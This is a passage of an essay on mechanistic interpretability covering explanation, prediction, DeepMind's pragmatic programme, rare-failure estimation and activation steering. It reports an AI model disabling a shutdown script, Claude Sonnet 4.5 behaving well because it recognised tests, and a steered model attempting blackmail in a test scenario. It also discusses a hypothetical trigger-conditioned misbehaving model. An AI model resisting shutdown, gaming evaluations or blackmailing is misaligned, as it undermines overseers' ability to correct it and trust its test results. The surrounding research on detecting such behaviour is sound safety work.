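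Wilkenfeld points out that the reductionist can handle irrelevant causes by penalizing length, because such causes make an explanation longer without adding useful answers. Correctness is harder to account for, because a false explanation may predict the result of every intervention anybody has tried. The reductionist therefore has to count possible interventions as well. For instance, in the network with three neurons that hold a, b and c, the claim that it stores a + b passed a million patching tests, but it fails once somebody looks at the neurons for a and b separately.

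After this change, the two sides would rarely disagree about which explanations are correct. Strevens and Khalifa could still say that an explanation predicts well because it is correct, while the reductionist would say that being correct consists in predicting well. This is a real philosophical disagreement, but both sides would test an explanation the same way.

### Does better prediction cost understanding?

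Chirimuuta argues that an explanation need not be strictly true, based on how neuroscientists decode brain activity. They try to infer intended arm movements from the firing of motor cortex neurons, so that a paralysed person could control a robotic arm. For nearly three decades, many used the population vector algorithm, published in 1986. Each neuron fires most for one direction of movement, and the algorithm combines these directions, giving more weight to more active neurons.

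The algorithm assumes neurons' preferred directions are spread evenly, which researchers now think is false. But it's easy to see how it works. If more of the neurons that prefer "left" become active, the estimated movement turns left. A neural network can decode the movement more accurately, but scientists can't easily tell how. Chirimuuta concludes that neuroscientists face a trade-off between predicting and understanding, and that false but simple models can provide understanding.

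Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that this conclusion confuses two things a scientist might understand, the model and the brain. They accept that complex models are harder to understand, but think such a model may still teach scientists more about the brain. They also distinguish two reasons a network is opaque. Training doesn't supply an explanation, and any explanation researchers find may be complicated. Interpretability research can help with the first problem. Chirimuuta thinks the second is enough to create the trade-off, because even if researchers could write down a network's equations, the equations would have far more terms than those of the older models.

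Crook and Kästner illustrate their view with two people who want to predict the result of five interacting factors. Bob's model adds two numbers. He understands it perfectly but predicts badly. Alice's model has five terms. She forgets one and sometimes mixes up the others, but still predicts better than Bob. Crook and Kästner conclude that, other things being equal, Alice understands the phenomenon better.

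The example shows that someone can get good predictions from a model they only partly understand, but it doesn't settle the dispute. As described, Alice and Bob's knowledge of the phenomenon differs only in how well they predict it, so the example relies on the assumption that better prediction brings more understanding. Chirimuuta already accepts that complex models predict better.

One of their examples from neuroscience is more convincing. Kozachkov and colleagues trained recurrent networks to hold items in memory. Some of the networks had connections that changed strength for a short time. Both kinds coped with distractions, but the networks with changing connections lost less of their ability when the researchers removed connections, and their activity was more like that of a monkey's prefrontal cortex. The comparison gave the researchers evidence about how memory may work in the brain,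 although they had not worked out each network's algorithm.

Beisbart takes a position between the two. He considers neural networks that forecast the weather almost as well as the best conventional models of the time. Scientists who use such a network usually don't know whether it contains an explanation of the weather, so they can't accept or reason with one. They may still learn something about the weather by studying the network closely.

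When the phenomenon is itself a neural network, the explanation takes the place of the neuroscientist's model. Wang and colleagues' simple three-step algorithm for GPT-2 would lead us to expect the model to fail when we remove its name-mover heads. The longer account, which includes backup heads, correctly predicts that the model will still mostly work. Crook and Kästner are right that the more complex explanation gives more understanding here. But if we kept adding detail until we had listed every weight, we would be back to the exact copy. More accurate prediction improves understanding only while a person can still use the explanation.

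### Grading an exact record

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* proposes comparing explanations by several "explanatory virtues", which it collects from four philosophical traditions. It gives most of these virtues a formula. Accuracy, for example, is the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true, and fruitfulness is the same probability for data that nobody had when they devised the explanation.

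Another virtue, from the physicist David Deutsch, is that a good explanation is hard to vary, which means that no small change would improve it. The paper defines this with a score:

score = log(accuracy) − complexity

Suppose an explanation takes 30 bits to state and gives the data a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰. Its score is the base-2 logarithm of that probability minus the explanation's length in bits, or −10 − 30 = −40. Adding an exception that takes 5 bits and raises the probability to 1 in 2⁸ lowers the score to −8 − 35 = −43, so the exception is not worth adding. Minimum description length minimizes the same total with the sign reversed, and surprise accounting adds up two similar quantities.

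The paper uses these virtues to grade the "straightforward explanation", the record of a network's arithmetic described earlier:

| Virtue | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the causal steps | Pass | It breaks the computation down into all its steps |
| Accuracy and precision | Pass | It represents the network completely |
| Falsifiability | Pass | It makes definite claims that someone can check |
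| Consistency | Pass | It contains no contradictions |
| Simplicity | Fail | It doesn't compress the weights |
| Unification | Fail | It treats each input separately |
| Fruitfulness | Fail | It makes no new predictions |
| Hard to vary | Fail | Small changes to single weights usually make no difference |
| General laws | Fail | It doesn't use or provide any |

An exact copy would do slightly better than this record because it would also give the right output for new inputs, which makes it fruitful by the paper's formula. Its main failing is that it is too long and includes every irrelevant detail. Its grade therefore depends heavily on how we measure simplicity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi say is still an open question in interpretability. They consider using the number of things an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to state it, or the length of the shortest program that could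 produce it. These measures can rank explanations differently.

The framework is more compatible than it looks with the reductionist view that understanding is just prediction over more cases. Several of its virtues are probabilities of data, so they measure prediction, and simplicity is a penalty on length. General laws have no formula, but they should help predict how other networks behave. Explanations of circuits score poorly on both laws and unification, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time. A reductionist would also want them to improve on both.

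### Disagreements that would change the research

Some of these disputes are about words. A reductionist who penalizes explanations for length and effort would rank them much as Wilkenfeld does, even if the reductionist calls the result "efficient prediction" and Wilkenfeld calls it "understanding". Whether understanding is a mental state or a set of abilities also makes little difference in practice, because Wilkenfeld's compressed representation is useful only to someone who can unpack it. Guest and colleagues' claim that experts already understand neural networks also depends partly on how they use the word "understand".

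Whose effort counts affects what kind of explanation researchers should look for. If only a computer's effort matters, they can search automatically for explanations that no person could read, as the Alignment Research Center hopes to do. If people have to use the explanation, researchers should look for familiar concepts and test the results on human readers.

It also matters whether an explanation may be false in places. Someone who agrees with Chirimuuta could stop at the three-step account of GPT-2, as long as it helps people reason about the model. Someone who insists on accuracy would have to include the backup heads and then investigate the layers of neurons that the account leaves out.

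*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues against studying mechanisms separately from behaviour. In biology and neuroscience, a mechanism is always the mechanism of some phenomenon, so scientists have to describe the phenomenon before they can explain it. Behaviour then helps them choose between possible mechanisms. Williams and colleagues recommend looking for unexpected behaviour in unusual cases, patterns in how a network breaks down, and other signs of particular algorithms. Such patterns exposed the faulty multipliers. A researcher who thought that understanding had nothing to do with prediction might skip these experiments and miss some of the easiest evidence to collect.

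Williams and colleagues also question whether there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. The number of features researchers find with sparse autoencoders depends on the settings they choose. One setting might give a single feature for punctuation, and another separate features for commas and full stops. Williams and colleagues think both sets may be useful for different purposes, just as biologists study both cells and organs. Researchers often treat the variation as a fault in the tool instead, because they expect the network to have one true set of features.

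Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree with Williams and colleagues, believing that each network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of the structures it has learned, and that a faithful explanation has to match it. A researcher who agrees with them should keep looking for a method that finds the same features whatever the settings, while one who sides with Williams and colleagues should choose the settings that best suit the purpose and report that purpose.

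## When is it enough to predict and steer without understanding?

Some purposes may not require understanding the algorithm a network has learned. A company that wants its chatbot to flatter users less needs a change that works, whether or not anyone can explain why. But an inspector who must judge how a model would act in untested situations needs some way to reason about them.

### The pragmatic programme

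Neel Nanda, the first author of the study of the network that adds modulo 113, runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. Its researchers now choose a goal that would help people prepare for far more capable AI, then measure their progress toward it with a "proxy task" on today's models. They start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and try elaborate methods only if these fail.

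The team was disappointed with the progress of reverse-engineering, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still make large errors when they rebuild a model's activations. When researchers remove part of a model, other parts compensate, as the backup heads in GPT-2 did, which makes interventions hard to interpret. Newer models complicate the work further because they reason at length, choose tokens partly at random and use outside tools. But they also behave in ways that matter more for safety, so researchers can study that behaviour directly.

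The team cites its work on sparse autoencoders as the main example of effort that simple tests could have redirected sooner. For much of 2024, its researchers tried to reduce the autoencoders' errors without knowing how small an error would be useful. They learned more by testing the autoencoders on a specific task. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were better for finding things nobody was looking for, such as features that are active when a question mentions a person or place the model has learned facts about. Artificially activating these features could make a model invent an answer instead of replying that it didn't know.

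In another case, researchers changed a model's behaviour without needing to look inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer and learned that the machine would shut down before the work was done. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they added that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

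The result is useful, but the experiment doesn't fully establish the explanation. A model with some reluctance to shut down might also comply if the instruction were strong enough. The new prompt controlled the behaviour whichever explanation is right, but predicting how the model would act under a weaker instruction would require knowing which one is.

Google DeepMind accepts successful prediction as a proxy task without rejecting understanding as a goal. It describes a project by Venhoff and Arcuschin that compared a reasoning model with the ordinary model it came from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks to go over its earlier work. The ordinary model could also backtrack fairly well when made to continue from "Wait", so Venhoff and Arcuschin guessed that it had the ability but did not use it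 at the right points. They built a hybrid in which the ordinary model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They learned something about what training had changed, without tracing a circuit.

### The case for aiming at full understanding

People who defend the more ambitious aim think the most useful knowledge often has no obvious use at first. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world. The commenter worries that researchers who consider only plans likely to prove useful within ten years will miss the most important discoveries. One reply is that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps, and that many people think such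 steps can substantially reduce the risks of AI. Another is that curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that now worries people.

Simon and colleagues compare neural networks to steam engines, which people built before they had a theory of heat. That theory, when it came, explained much more than engines. The researchers expect a theory of deep learning to replace some of the trial and error in designing networks. They also expect it to help governments, which they think will struggle to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe. They do not want a theory of every detail, which they compare to a map the size of the world. They hope their theory will support mechanistic interpretability as physics supports biology.

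*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique from 2026, objects more specifically to how the pragmatic programme chooses its methods. It argues that interpretability research requires resources that methods based only on behaviour do not. If researchers judge both by the same practical scores, the projects that survive will be those that raise the score, whether or not they produce understanding. Its proposed remedy is for researchers to commit to either understanding or practical results. This seems too strict, since Bai and colleagues used the multiplication network's missing running totals both to explain its failure and to repair it. But the warning about selection is sound, because we may learn nothing about future tasks from a simple method that does best on current ones.

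The two sides also disagree about how incomplete an account can safely be. A summary of Wiblin's 2025 interview with Nanda suggests that picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help people "muddle through", provided they combine interpretability with other techniques. That may be enough for ordinary faults, but the missed concepts could include the one that matters most, especially if a model behaves well only when its inputs look like a test. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

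In 2026, neither the pragmatic nor the ambitious programme displaced the other. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* still calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and presents a new version of them. In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues list the two programmes among six orientations and treat the question of when mechanistic understanding is necessary as an open problem.

According to Google DeepMind, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic starts with an interesting behaviour and explores it freely, often for weeks, before looking for a practical task. Lindsey finds such tasks useful for checking results but not for deciding what to try. Google DeepMind thinks this approach suits a team with good judgement and early access to new models, but recommends stricter time limits on exploration for most others.

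### Failures too rare to appear in a test

If a model fails on one input in ten million and answers a billion questions a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. Testers would probably never see it happen. For a failure with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n random tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails on one input in ten million, there is a 99.3 per cent chance that 65,536 random tests will find no failures. The testers would then estimate the probability of failure as zero, as they would for a failure a trillion times rarer. Low-probability estimation is the problem of estimating such probabilities more accurately than random testing does, with the same amount of computation.

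In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton gives the example of a model that misbehaves only if it concludes that 2032 has arrived. Testers could change the dates on some news articles, but the model might detect other details that didn't fit. Hilton imagines that three neurons each check one such detail, and that the model misbehaves only when all three are active.

Suppose each of the three neurons is active on one test input in 1,000, independently of the others. In 65,536 tests, each would be active about 66 times, but all three would almost certainly never be active together. Someone who had learned from the weights what the three neurons do could multiply their probabilities and estimate that the failure occurs on one input in a billion, without knowing any input that triggers it. That estimate would be wrong if the neurons were not independent, so the person would also have to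 know what makes each one active.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used tokens that the models rarely output, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, as a stand-in for a catastrophe. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, then limited each method to 65,536 runs.

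The first type of method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare token and corrects for having searched. If the search makes an input 1,000 times as likely as normal, a success on that input counts as a thousandth of a success. The second type fits a statistical description to the model's activations and works out how often they would lead to the token. Its best version splits each final activation into two parts, one of which favours the rare token, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and it assumes that the two parts are independent.

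Both types did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find an input that produces the token, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a chosen hash, yet the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the function's output as random. Jane Street's puzzle network is a real case. Once Alex knew that it checked for a single MD5 hash, he could have calculated from that alone how rarely a random text would produce a 1, without finding such a text.

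No method has yet used that kind of knowledge on trained language models. The method that recombines activations uses only the end of the network. Hilton acknowledged this when a listener asked how it differed from studying outputs. He said that methods based on behaviour were "kind of in the lead", though he expects methods that use a network's structure to win eventually.

The ranking also depends on how researchers score the estimates. The original score was undefined for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used a score that needs no such adjustment. They found that importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while recombining activations tended to overestimate.

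Their own method divides a rare event into more likely steps. For example, nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance make a one-in-a-billion event. The method starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, varies them and repeats. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the older activation method did best because it tended to overestimate. An inspector who fears a catastrophe might therefore prefer the less accurate method. Neither method requires knowing how the model chooses a token.

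The Alignment Research Center's method for random networks, described earlier, makes more use of structure because it follows the distribution of activations through every layer. Wu and colleagues tested it on the probability that an output would exceed a threshold. For probabilities of around one in 570,000, its typical error was under 30 per cent, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. For probabilities that small, sampling with the same amount of computation does worse than always guessing zero. But these networks were untrained, so the method used their weights and arithmetic, not a learned algorithm.

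Wu and colleagues hope to train networks on such estimates, which could teach a network to avoid a disaster that never occurred during training. In a first trial, they successfully trained one small network to imitate another this way. The method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable once a network's weights are no longer random.

### Finding and repairing faults

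When debugging, researchers have already seen the failure, an advantage they lack in low-probability estimation, but they still have to find a change that corrects it without causing others. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) collects cases where internal explanations helped and cases where they did not.

One of the successes is a network that assesses knee arthritis from X-rays. Its designers trained it to identify medical concepts first, such as bone spurs, and to base its assessment on them. Its accuracy improved significantly when experts corrected the concepts it had got wrong. The experts could control a meaningful intermediate step without knowing how the network recognised a bone spur. However, correcting the concepts for one X-ray didn't repair the network for the next. The method also depends on experts to choose the concepts, and those concepts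 may not suit another task or even another set of X-rays.

A second success is Sieve, a set of sparse autoencoders trained on computer code. Researchers used it to adjust features related to regular expressions, a notation for describing patterns in text, which improved a language model's results on the relevant coding tasks. Again, they could control the model through a readable feature without explaining how the model writes code.

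Google DeepMind describes a third kind of repair, which prevents a fault during training. Casademunt and Juang wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading clue present in every training example, without changing the data. After several failed attempts, they found directions in the activations for the unwanted concept and removed them while the model trained. They had to know which concept to block and where to find it, but not how the model would have used it.

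Other attempts at repair have been less successful. Lee and colleagues report that the same change to a feature often works on some inputs and fails on others, or affects several behaviours at once. In one case, a feature for refusing requests, found in chat-formatted data, did not generalise to ordinary web text.

Lee and colleagues explain one cause with an imaginary translation system. Spanish requires a gender for "doctor", and the system chooses the masculine form when a certain neuron is active. In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so two explanations of the neuron fit equally well. They disagree only about new cases:

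| Person in the sentence | If the neuron detects doctors | If the neuron detects men |
|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | Active | Active |
| Female doctor | Active | Inactive |
| Male nurse | Inactive | Active |

Disabling the neuron could reduce bias if it detects doctors, but if it detects men, disabling it could make the system mistranslate sentences that clearly refer to a man. An engineer who knew what the neuron detects could predict which would happen, but testing the repair only on familiar data would not be enough to tell.

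Lee and colleagues think an explanation used for debugging should make falsifiable claims, be reproducible, and predict new behaviour. They judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, and networks built around experts' concepts fail on prediction, though both can still be useful for repairs.

Bai and colleagues came closest to using the algorithm when they repaired the multiplication network, but even they only needed to know that the network was missing the running total. For repairs, knowing which step has gone wrong may often be enough.

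### Steering by adding a direction

Steering needs even less. A researcher collects a model's activations on texts that have some property and on texts that don't, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other. Adding a multiple λ of the difference changes the model's behaviour:

new activation = old activation + λ × (average with the property − average without it)

Suppose two neurons have average activations of 4 and 1 on texts that look like tests, and 2 and 3 on other texts. The differences are 2 and −2. If their activations on a new text are 5 and 0, subtracting these differences gives 3 and 2, which should make the model less likely to treat the text as a test. We can do this without knowing how the model recognises tests or what later layers do with the changed activations.

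Anthropic used steering to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had fallen to 0 per cent, but Google DeepMind reports that the model had become much better at noticing tests and behaved well to pass them. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction representing this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses this case to argue for simple methods and practical goals.

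Steering can also help with prediction. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied how often models give harmful answers to requests they usually refuse. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of 313 such requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply. When 10,000 replies to each request were randomly sampled, it answered 74 per cent of the requests harmfully at least once.

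Angell and colleagues avoided generating so many replies by steering the model to give harmful answers more often, then correcting for the steering. If the steered model is 50 times as likely as the original to give a certain answer, they count that answer as one fiftieth of an answer. They could calculate this ratio because both models assign a probability to every token. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and the method also worked for flattery and invented facts.

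Here steering let the prediction take less compute, and the correction meant that nobody had to explain why steering worked. A poor choice of direction would mostly make the estimates less precise, though they could still be too low if the steered model rarely gave the kinds of harmful answer that the original gives. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording could change the risk of a request by several orders of magnitude, but their estimates for a set of requests could still predict the average and worst risks for new ones.

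The Sonnet result had no such correction. The difference between two averages includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of texts, so subtracting it may change more than the model's awareness of being tested. Google DeepMind says that verifying that such results are not side effects is a core difficulty. One direction led Sonnet to attempt blackmail in a test scenario, while several others stopped it from mentioning that it was in a test but did not lead it to attempt blackmail. Lindsey's team could not choose the direction that produced the most misbehaviour, because that would have biased the measurement. Steering was enough to show that the original score of 0 per cent was misleading. To decide which steered model behaves as Sonnet would outside a test, researchers would need to know more about how Sonnet uses the belief that it is being tested.
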